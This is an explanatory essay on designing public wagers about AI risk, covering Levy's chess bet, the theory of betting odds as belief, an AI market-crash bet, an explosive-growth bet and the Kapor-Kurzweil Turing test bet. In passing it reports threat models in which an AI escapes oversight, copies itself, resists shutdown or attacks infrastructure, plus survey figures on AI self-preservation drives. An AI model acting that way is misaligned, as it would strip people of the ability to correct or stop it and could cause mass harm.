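# Public bets on AI risk: how to design wagers that resolve clearly and change minds

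## What a public bet is and what people dispute about AI risk

A public bet is a wager whose parties publish its terms and stakes before anyone knows the outcome. Academics have used such bets for decades to make disagreements about the future specific, and people who argue over the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now challenge one another to bet publicly. The most extreme danger is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. Some researchers think AI will more likely than not cause one, while others think the idea is barely worth discussing. To bet on it, the two sides would have to agree on an event, a date and a sum of money, which is difficult.

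One of the oldest bets about AI was about chess. It was simple, ran its full ten years and had a clear winner, so it is a convenient example for learning the vocabulary.

### David Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, went to an AI conference in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in AI, in a friendly game. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that McCarthy answered that within ten years a computer program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took on half of McCarthy's stake.

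The sum was large for Levy. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that he was earning £895 a year and chose the figure arbitrarily, not expecting McCarthy to accept. A few weeks before, he had beaten one of the existing programs without much trouble. The men shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978. Other researchers joined later. Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to bet on five years, but Levy told him those terms would be unfair to Papert, and they bet £250 on ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500 and added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop. That brought the total to £1,250, and nobody ever wrote the terms down.

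The deciding match took place in Toronto in August and September 1978. Levy played Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin and running on a powerful machine in Minnesota. Levy (1978) described the games a few weeks later in his chess column in The Spectator. He nearly lost the first game, but the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns up. He won the second and third with what he called his anti-computer strategy, doing nothing very carefully until the program weakened its own position. He then needed only half a point from the remaining three games to tie the match, which was enough to win the bet. So in the fourth game he experimented by trying to out-calculate the program in sharp positions, and lost. He returned to his earlier strategy in the fifth game and won, making the score 3½–1½. The sixth game was not played.

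Three of the four losers paid promptly. The fourth, Kozdrowicki, did not pay or respond constructively to calls and letters, as Levy complained in a February 1979 letter available in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*.

Levy won the bet but still made a large update, a change in the probability he gave to a claim, toward his opponents' view. In 1973 he had dismissed a computer world champion as something out of science fiction. After winning, he wrote in his November 1978 column that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible in 1968 and that a program might well be world champion "within a decade or two". In a 1979 interview with Omni magazine, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said that he would have called the prospect nonsense ten years earlier but was now absolutely sure of it.

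Levy still went on to bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years. He won that bet too, beating the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, though he thought one of the four points might have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. By then he could see programs improving and wanted no more bets, so he put $1,000 towards a prize for the first team to beat him, and Omni added $4,000. In December 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him in London, in what The Spectator (1989) called a "crushing 4-0 victory". Levy told the Computer History Museum that he had predicted exactly that score. The world championship forecast also came true. The museum's *Endgame* recounts how Deep Thought's successor at IBM, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, nineteen years after Levy's column.

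### The parts and kinds of bet

Every bet starts from a *claim*, here that a program would beat Levy at chess within ten years. The *stake* is what each side pays if it loses, and the *odds* are the ratio between the two stakes. Levy and his opponents seem to have bet at even odds, £1,250 against £1,250. Suppose one side stakes *a* on the event happening, the other stakes *b* against it, and the event has probability *p*. The first side's expected gain is *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is zero when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). This value is the *implied probability*. At even odds it is 50%, so McCarthy could expect to gain if he put a program's chances above one half, and Levy could if he put them below. Levy thought they were close to zero. If he had thought the chance was 5%, he could have staked £9,500 against McCarthy's £500 and still expected to break even, but £9,500 was more than ten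 years' pay for him.

The *resolution criterion* is the written rule that specifies which observable facts make each side the winner. Levy's bet had only a handshake. Everyone took "beat" to mean winning a match, but Chess 4.7 did win one game against Levy, and he could have lost the money under a looser reading. The match also ran into September, past the agreed date. Neither point caused a quarrel, probably because of the people involved rather than the terms.

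A *resolver* is the person, panel or data source that applies the criterion. Levy's main bet, made in 1968, didn't need an appointed resolver because a chess score could settle it. In 1977 he bet Vladimir Arlazarov, who helped create the Soviet program Kaissa, a case of Scotch against a case of vodka over whether a computer could master a particular rook ending. Judging correct play in such an ending takes expertise, so they agreed on the endgame authority Yuri Averbakh as arbiter. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy learned about a year later that he owed the Scotch. The *horizon* is the time between making a bet and the latest date on which the parties can settle it, which was ten years for the 1968 bet.

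Levy's wager was a private agreement between two people at a party, and it became public because Levy kept writing about it. In a registered wager, a third party publishes the terms and usually takes charge of the stakes at the start, which would have solved the problem with Kozdrowicki. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts instead of betting against a fixed opponent. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, observers read a price of 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%. Some people stake only their reputations, by putting their names to opposing forecasts. The Omni prize resembled a bet but was not one, because the challengers staked nothing.

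### What people dispute about AI risk

Levy and McCarthy's chess bet had one question with one answer. An argument about AI risk usually involves at least four questions: when AI will surpass people, whether it will acquire dangerous goals, whether it could overpower humanity if it did, and whether society will respond in time. People often argue about several of these at once.

The first dispute is about timing. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. By contrast, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement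 according to which those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

Field's respondents disagreed about whether advanced AI would have goals of its own. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own. Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. These figures are rough because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten of those who did were safety researchers.

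Whether AI could overpower humanity depends only partly on its goals, since a system that seeks control might be unable to get it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the usual fears: a system that escapes oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and attacks infrastructure or helps make biological weapons. The simplest reply is that people can switch it off. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always do that. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

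Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, have both argued their positions on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments made by the podcast's guests. LeCun argued that new technology has always produced countermeasures, that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI as a spam filter screens out junk, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever made to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that extinction would leave no second try. Neither man disputes the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast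 capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast's debate on existential risk, where guests differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate on AI companionship. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, and nobody cross-examined them. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for would-be bettors, because a bet on a forecast can have a set date and a clear winner. A causal belief has to yield a forecast before anyone can bet on it.

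The remaining dispute is over how society will respond. *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. An optimist can accept everything the pessimists say about dangerous AI and still expect governments and companies to act in time.

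### How far apart the published estimates are

People in the field compress all of this into one number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes the worst kind of catastrophe. Several insiders published theirs in September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three of these figures, and Scribner collected others, some older.

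| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | no date reported | Scribner |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | no date reported | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
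| Elon Musk | about 20% | p(doom) | no date reported | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | no date reported | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | p(doom) | no date reported | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
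| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | no date reported | Scribner |

Some of the enormous spread in these estimates may not reflect disagreement. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Williams's 70% assumes that society does not respond, so it isn't comparable with a figure that allows for a response. Most of the estimates have no date, and others have no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Surveys have the same difficulty. Experts polled by MIT and the University of Queensland gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm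 from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, but catastrophic harm need not mean extinction.

Even a carefully stated forecast can be misreported within days. Hubinger wrote that he put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which cuts the horizon by more than half. Shendruk mainly objects that no data support such figures, and Hinton largely concedes this. He told CNN that anyone who offers a probability like his own is "really just making a wild guess". A bet would require Hubinger and a sceptic to agree in writing on an event, a date and odds, though it would not supply the missing data.

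Once the date arrives, the bettors would have to decide who was right about the event and what the result shows about the larger claim behind the bet, and these questions are easy to confuse. Levy was right about the event in 1978, but he did much worse on the larger claim, since he had thought a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. McCarthy sent his cheque with a friendly letter saying that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force, from programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. He thought even a computer's victory by that method would have shown little about machine intelligence. A bet that AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2028 could have just as clear a winner and still leave people arguing about what goals such an AI would have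 and whether anyone could stop it.

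## What accepting or refusing a bet shows about belief

Levy staked more than half a year's pay on his first chess bet, and most people would take that as proof that he meant what he said. Philosophers and economists have used the same idea to measure belief, but their method relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real bettors. Accepting a bet is therefore weaker evidence of what someone believes than it seems, and refusing one is even weaker evidence.

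### Betting odds as a measure of belief

The argument requires that a person accepts a bet whenever its expected gain is positive, values a dollar equally whether or not the event happens, and is motivated only by money. Someone who then bets on an event must think it more likely than the odds imply, and someone who refuses must think it no more likely than that. If you offer the same person bets at different odds, the implied probability at which they stop accepting is the probability they assign to the event.

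The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1931), in his posthumously published essay *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which we can measure by the bets a person will accept. He thought the old method of finding the lowest odds a person would take was basically sound but inexact, because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty and because some people enjoy betting while others hate it. He therefore started with "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth makes no difference in itself to the person. Choices between gambles on these propositions show how much the person values different outcomes, and Ramsey could then use those values, instead of money, to measure the person's other beliefs.

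In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar idea. In his version, you name a price for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and your opponent decides whether to buy the contract from you or sell it to you. If your price is higher than your probability, your opponent can sell you the contract for more than you think it is worth, and if your price is lower, your opponent can buy it for less. Your safest price is therefore your probability. An ordinary bet gives much less information, because it only shows whether each person's probability is above or below the one implied by the odds.

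Both men also used betting to explain why beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a market crash and a 60% chance to no crash, and so pays 60 cents for a $1 contract on each. They have spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever happens. Ramsey described this as having a "book" made against you. Avoiding it requires only consistency. A person who gives a crash 99% and no crash 1% is safe from a guaranteed loss but may still be badly wrong. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of these numbers and instead treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their chances.

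### The AI market crash bet

A bet from May 2025 is useful for testing the argument because both sides published their beliefs and motives as well as the terms. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, bet on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt, who wants to restrict AI companies, staked $5,000 on a crash. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, staked $25,000 against it. They defined a crash as at least two of the following:

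- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The implied probability is 5,000 / 30,000, or one in six. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, so he expected to gain 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, so he expected to gain 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800. Together they expected to gain $6,300, although the bet only moves money between them. That sum is the 21-point gap between their probabilities multiplied by the $30,000 at stake.

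So far both men had behaved as the argument predicts. But on 19 May, eleven days after announcing the bet, Remmelt cut his estimate to about one in eight because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. He recognised that his expected loss at that probability was $1,250, but he kept to the bet because he had committed to it. An open bet is evidence of what someone believed when they made it, and they may since have changed their mind.

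Emre Kaplan, a commenter, also pointed out a problem with the event they bet on. The criteria required revenues to fall by at least half, but Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment and leave subscription revenue mostly intact. Remmelt agreed that revenue was an indirect measure. He had first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch did not want interest rates, tariffs or a general market fall to decide the bet. They discussed venture-capital activity, Anthropic's valuation and the share of AI start-ups at the accelerator Y Combinator, but found a problem with each. They compromised on revenue, and Remmelt noted that he had got long odds in exchange. His 25% was therefore a belief about a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the disputed claim. He also expected a crash by 2029, three years after the bet's deadline.

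Abramovitch has won on the written terms, even though the deadline is still a few weeks away. In the 2026 comments on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Lee Bousfield worked out that a crash under the criteria had become impossible, because OpenAI had earned $13.1 billion in 2025 and both companies had also passed their thresholds for 2026. Abramovitch agreed, said he had asked Remmelt for payment, and offered to make a similar bet again. Neither Abramovitch nor Remmelt had reported a payment there by June 2026, though the terms do not require Remmelt to pay before the year ends.

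Later figures are even further from the thresholds. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 83 times its full-year threshold. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026.

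Investment has not collapsed so far either. The bettors had considered using a fall in Anthropic's valuation below $30 billion as a test, but The Straits Times reported in November that the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Remmelt's forecast for 2029 is still open. He argued that AI companies were spending too much to run products that were becoming interchangeable, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had slipped back into an operating loss.

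### Motives other than belief

Two people with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same bet if one is richer, because most people dislike risking a large part of their savings, even at favourable odds. Economists often model this by assuming that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, someone with $10,000 should take Remmelt's side only if they think a crash is at least 36% likely. With $100,000, the threshold falls to 19%, close to the bet's implied probability of 17%. Someone who thinks a crash is 25% likely, as Remmelt first did, would need about $23,000 before accepting made sense.

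Smaller stakes nearly remove this distortion. At $50 against $250, the person with $10,000 should accept at any probability above about 17%. A commenter, titotal, asked what advantage the larger bet had over one at exactly those stakes. Abramovitch replied that small bets are a cheap way to send a signal and that larger sums force people to be a little more serious. Another commenter, Jason, answered that seriousness depends on the stake relative to a person's income and resources, and Remmelt added that his own income was not high. I think both sides have a point, because small stakes measure belief more accurately if people take them seriously but give people less reason to do so.

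Two other participants in the discussion agreed on odds but lowered the stakes. Vasco Grilo offered to pay David Manheim $10,000 if US unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027, against $5,000 from Manheim if it did not. Grilo calculated that Manheim should expect to gain if he put the chance of unemployment that high above one third. Manheim accepted the odds but asked to reduce the stakes to $2,000 against $1,000, and Grilo later announced a bet. An observer who saw only Manheim's reluctance to stake $5,000 might have doubted his forecast.

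Remmelt had a further reason to bet, because money would be more useful to him after a crash. He called the bet a hedge and planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist the weakened AI companies. If he valued a dollar after a crash at 1.4 times a dollar without one, he would break even at a one-in-eight probability of a crash, the estimate he adopted after eleven days. An AI crash was not ethically neutral for him in Ramsey's sense. Bets on a catastrophe have the opposite problem, because money may be worth little or nothing afterwards.

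Publicity can also make a bet worth accepting when the bettor expects to lose money on it. If Remmelt had valued the attention at $1,250 or more, he could have thought his chance of winning was only one in eight and still not expected to be worse off. Other people fear losing in public more than they want to win in public, so they refuse bets they expect to win.

Finally, people look for the best return, so the bets they offer or refuse may not show what they believe. Before he agreed terms with Abramovitch, Remmelt had publicly asked for someone to stake $25,000 against his $3,125, which implies only an 11% chance of a crash. One reader told him that these odds made him look optimistic about AI, but he was trying to get favorable odds. He had guessed that the chance of a crash that year, loosely defined, was about 40%, though he said he would lower it for precise criteria. On the other side,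 someone as confident as Abramovitch might have preferred to buy shares in AI companies, hoping to earn more than the bet's maximum return of 20% on his $25,000 stake over about twenty months.

### Why an offer should make the other side reconsider

Ramsey also noticed that proposing a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. If a well-informed person is eager to bet against you, they may know something you don't. Economists later proved that, under strong assumptions, this suspicion should prevent the bet.

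Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before receiving any private information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

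The crash bet can illustrate this, with some invented assumptions. Suppose both men started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and then studied independent evidence. Remmelt's evidence must have multiplied his odds by three to bring him to 25% (1 to 3), and Abramovitch's must have multiplied his by three eighths to bring him to 4% (1 to 24). Once they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was and combine it with his own. Together the two factors multiply the starting odds by nine eighths, which brings both men to 1 to 8, or about 11%. At that probability Remmelt would expect to lose $1,667 on the agreed terms and would withdraw. Changing the betting odds would not help, because any terms that gave one man an expected gain would give the other an equal expected loss.

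Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended this reasoning to trade. They considered risk-averse traders who start from a Pareto optimal position, where no exchange could benefit one without harming another, and then receive private information. They proved that if the traders have rational expectations, they can never agree to trade because of that information. Before agreeing to a deal, each trader considers that the other would accept it only if it looked profitable from the other side.

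People do bet, so at least one of the assumptions must be false, most likely the common prior. A person who treats AI as one more technology and a person who treats it as a new kind of agent may read the same evidence differently, and learning each other's probabilities will not make them agree. LeCun and Yampolskiy have both heard the opposing case many times and still disagree. Many bettors also think their opponent has reasoned badly, as both sides easily can, and so learn little from the opponent's confidence.

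The starting position may not be optimal either. Remmelt wanted more money in a world where AI companies were weak, and Abramovitch could supply it at a price, so they had a reason to trade even if their beliefs had been the same. The theorem also requires more calculation than two people haggling in a comment section can do. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations let economists avoid explaining how prices form, by assuming that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price.

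Still, Remmelt did later reconsider, much as predicted, but too late to stop the bet. When he cut his estimate to one in eight, he remarked that Abramovitch had thought the matter through carefully. He gave revenue growth as his reason, so it is unclear how much Abramovitch's confidence contributed.

### Betting as discipline and the right to refuse

Some economists defend betting mainly because it penalizes careless talk. In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver offered the television host Joe Scarborough a $1,000 charity bet on the US presidential election, which Scarborough had called a toss-up. Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University defended the offer in a blog post, calling a bet "a tax on bullshit". The crash bet illustrates the size of such a tax. A pundit who publicly claimed a 25% chance of a crash, but privately agreed with Abramovitch that it was 4%, would expect to lose $3,800 by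 taking Remmelt's side. Someone who sincerely believed the 25% figure would expect to gain.

Tabarrok's colleague Bryan Caplan wrote a "bettor's oath" for people who want to hold themselves to this standard. They promise, when challenged, to bet on their words, refine them or recant. Refining may be the most useful of these for disputes about AI, and it can clarify a claim even if no money changes hands. Before Remmelt and Abramovitch agreed on terms for a bet about whether the AI market would crash, they distinguished a fall in investment from a fall in revenue, and an AI crash from a general recession.

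The oath does not justify treating every refusal as a retreat. Scarborough had called the election a toss-up, and a person who believes that would expect to gain nothing from a bet at even odds. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within ten years is alarming, but someone who put the chance at 15% should still refuse to bet on extinction at even odds, even if every premise of the betting argument were true. Their refusal would show only that they thought the chance was no more than 50%.

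People also turn down bets because they object to gambling, doubt the other side will pay, dislike the resolution criterion or have no savings to spare. A refusal becomes stronger evidence about what someone believes as more of these reasons are ruled out. Someone might give an event a 30% chance, but refuse both to bet on it at an implied probability of 10% and to bet against it at 60%. If the sum is trivial and they wrote the terms themselves, it is reasonable to wonder whether they believe their number. Even then, they might just hate betting, so it makes sense to ask for a forecast instead.

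### Scoring forecasts without money

A scoring rule gives each forecaster credit according to the probability they stated and what then happened. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

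The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believed 25% and said so would expect to score −0.56, but one who believed 25% and reported 4% would expect −0.84. Applied to the crash bet, the rule gives these scores:

| Forecast | Probability of a crash | Score if no crash | Score if crash |
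|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt, 8 May 2025 | 25% | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| Implied by the bet | 16.7% | −0.18 | −1.79 |
| Remmelt, 19 May 2025 | 12.5% | −0.13 | −2.08 |
| Abramovitch, 8 May 2025 | 4% | −0.04 | −3.22 |

People can take part without savings or an opponent, and two people who agree can both earn a good score. Remmelt also gets credit for his update, which didn't help him in the bet. But a score only motivates people who care about it, and a careless forecaster loses no money.

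The scores also show how little a single result can reveal about who is the better forecaster. Abramovitch gave the actual outcome a probability of 96% and Remmelt originally gave it 75%, so the outcome favours Abramovitch's forecast by a factor of 1.28. An observer who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now favour Abramovitch's by about 56% to 44%. A crash would have favoured Remmelt's by more than six to one. Abramovitch wins the full $5,000 even though the outcome is fairly weak evidence that his forecast was better. Only a longer series of forecasts could show whether he is generally the better judge.

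Scoring a forecast still requires an event, a date and a resolution criterion, as a bet does. If AI caused no catastrophe by an agreed date, Yampolskiy's 99.99% would score −9.2, but no one can score a forecast that has no deadline.

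## Resolution criteria, judges and ambiguity

Many people discover the faults in a resolution criterion only when the deadline arrives, but they can look for them sooner with what decision analysts call the clairvoyance test. The test is to imagine an observer who knows every fact about the future but will not interpret anything. If this observer could name the winner from the written terms alone, the terms are clear.

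The claim that AI will be dangerous by 2030 is too vague to resolve clearly, because someone who could list every accident, crime and near miss up to that date would still have to ask what "dangerous" means. The revenue thresholds in Remmelt and Abramovitch's crash bet are much clearer, because that person would only need to know which accounts to look at.

A bet can pass this test and still be impossible to settle, because a real resolver, unlike the imaginary all-knowing observer, knows only what people manage to find out. Bettors therefore need a well-defined event that somebody will be able to check by the deadline.

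### A bet on explosive growth

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet on whether AI would soon make the US economy grow explosively. Within two days he and four others had agreed on the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The stakes total $60,000 for and $240,000 against, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the implied probability of explosive growth is 20%.

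Roughly, the bet is about whether US output per person will grow by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. It normally grows by about 2%. The written criterion is more exact. Let *G*(*Q*) be real gross domestic product (GDP) per person in quarter *Q*. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the last one of 2033,

*G*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *G* in any quarter up to *Q* − 4.

In a steadily growing economy, the highest earlier figure is the one from exactly a year before, so the formula measures ordinary annual growth. It also prevents the common mistake of treating an annualized quarterly rate as a full year's growth. US statisticians usually announce quarterly growth as the annual growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted all year. Growth of 3.6% in one quarter would be reported as 15%, but it would not be enough to win this bet.

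Moll posted the clause about the previous peak on 15 August to exclude a rebound from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and is back at 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3%, but people are still poorer than before the slump. But the clause would also exclude some real booms. If output fell from 100 to 90 and AI then raised it by 15% in a year, it would reach 103.5, only 3.5% above the old peak.

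The bettors also named a single data series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) figure for real GDP per capita, and specified its table and code. Otherwise the losing side could look for a more favorable statistic, such as total GDP, household income or growth adjusted with a different measure of inflation.

MacAskill added that "per capita" means per human, so that his side would not lose because statisticians had started to count AI systems in the population. If output rose by 30% and counting AI systems also raised the official population by 30%, output per head would not grow. Under the clause, the bettors would divide by the human population instead.

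The remaining clauses deal with revisions to GDP figures. The BEA issues three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and revises them again in later years. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the third estimate for that quarter, so a tiny error in an early figure can't decide who gets $300,000. Revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet. If no quarter has qualified when the BEA first publishes its figure for the fourth quarter of 2033, the other side wins, unless that figure is in the 14.5% to 15.5% range.

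These rules leave a small oddity. Suppose the third estimate for some quarter in 2030 is 14.2%. If a revision a year later raises it to 15.2%, which is inside the band, the bettors go back to the third estimate and nobody wins yet. If the revision raises it to 15.6%, which is outside the band, the fast-growth side wins at once on a literal reading.

If the BEA abandons the series or the parties disagree, a neutral arbiter decides. The parties have not yet chosen an arbiter, and the terms include no procedure for choosing one. In a serious dispute, they could therefore have to settle who should arbitrate first. The bet consists of three separate pairs (MacAskill against Moll, Albanie against Ho and Cohen against Ho), which makes clear who owes whom. But nobody holds the stakes, so the winners will depend on the losers' honour, as Levy did with Kozdrowicki.

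The largest gap is between the title and the criterion. The title refers to AI-driven growth, but the fast-growth side would also win if a war economy or a change in statistical methods produced the same number. And if AI took off in the middle of 2033, growth might not reach 15% over a full year until 2034, too late to count. The clairvoyant observer could still name the winner in all these cases. The bettors accepted that the criterion could give the wrong answer to the question that interested them because it left them little to argue about.

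### A staged test and a trusted judge

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its figures whether or not anyone has bet on them, but no agency regularly publishes a measure of whether computers can pass for people. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, therefore had to design their own test when they bet on the question. They registered their public bet on Long Bets, a website for bets between named people. It is run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (2002) records Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

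In the test that Alan Turing described in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and computers and try to tell which is which. Turing did not specify how long they should talk or how expert the judges should be. The rules that Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published for the bet fill in most of this:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, take two of the seats and choose someone with a middle-ground position for the third. If they can't agree, Long Now chooses.
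2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges should not know even by reputation.
3. Each judge chats with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
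5. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils.

The ranking guards against generous judges. Suppose two of the three judges call everyone human, so the computer passes based on the labels. If the three judges rank it 2, 3 and 1, its median rank is 2. If the foils' median ranks are 4, 3 and 1, the computer matches or beats only one of them, so it fails.

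Some versions of the Turing test are much looser. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations, when the bar was 30%. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. Kurzweil stood to gain but did not think so. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The announcement was easy to dismiss because he and Kapor had agreed in 2002 on a test with two-hour interviews.

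Even these rules leave much for the committee to decide. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impractical or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. The definition of a human also excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, and gives the use of an external computer as an example. Read strictly, this could now disqualify a foil who thinks with the help of a chatbot.

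Kapor and Kurzweil's bet was still open in October 2025. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and the 525 who had answered gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass. A computer that could pass does not win until somebody stages the test, and anyone who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 must raise the money for it. A clear pass would reveal little about extinction risk, but a two-hour interview with a sceptical judge is close to what the two men disagreed about.

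Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI soon, made a bet with almost no protocol. His opponent paid him $1,000 up front, and Kokotajlo will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Ramana Kumar is the arbiter, and the guideline is whether he agrees on "6/7/2030" that "there is convincing evidence that there is an operational Artificial General Intelligence".

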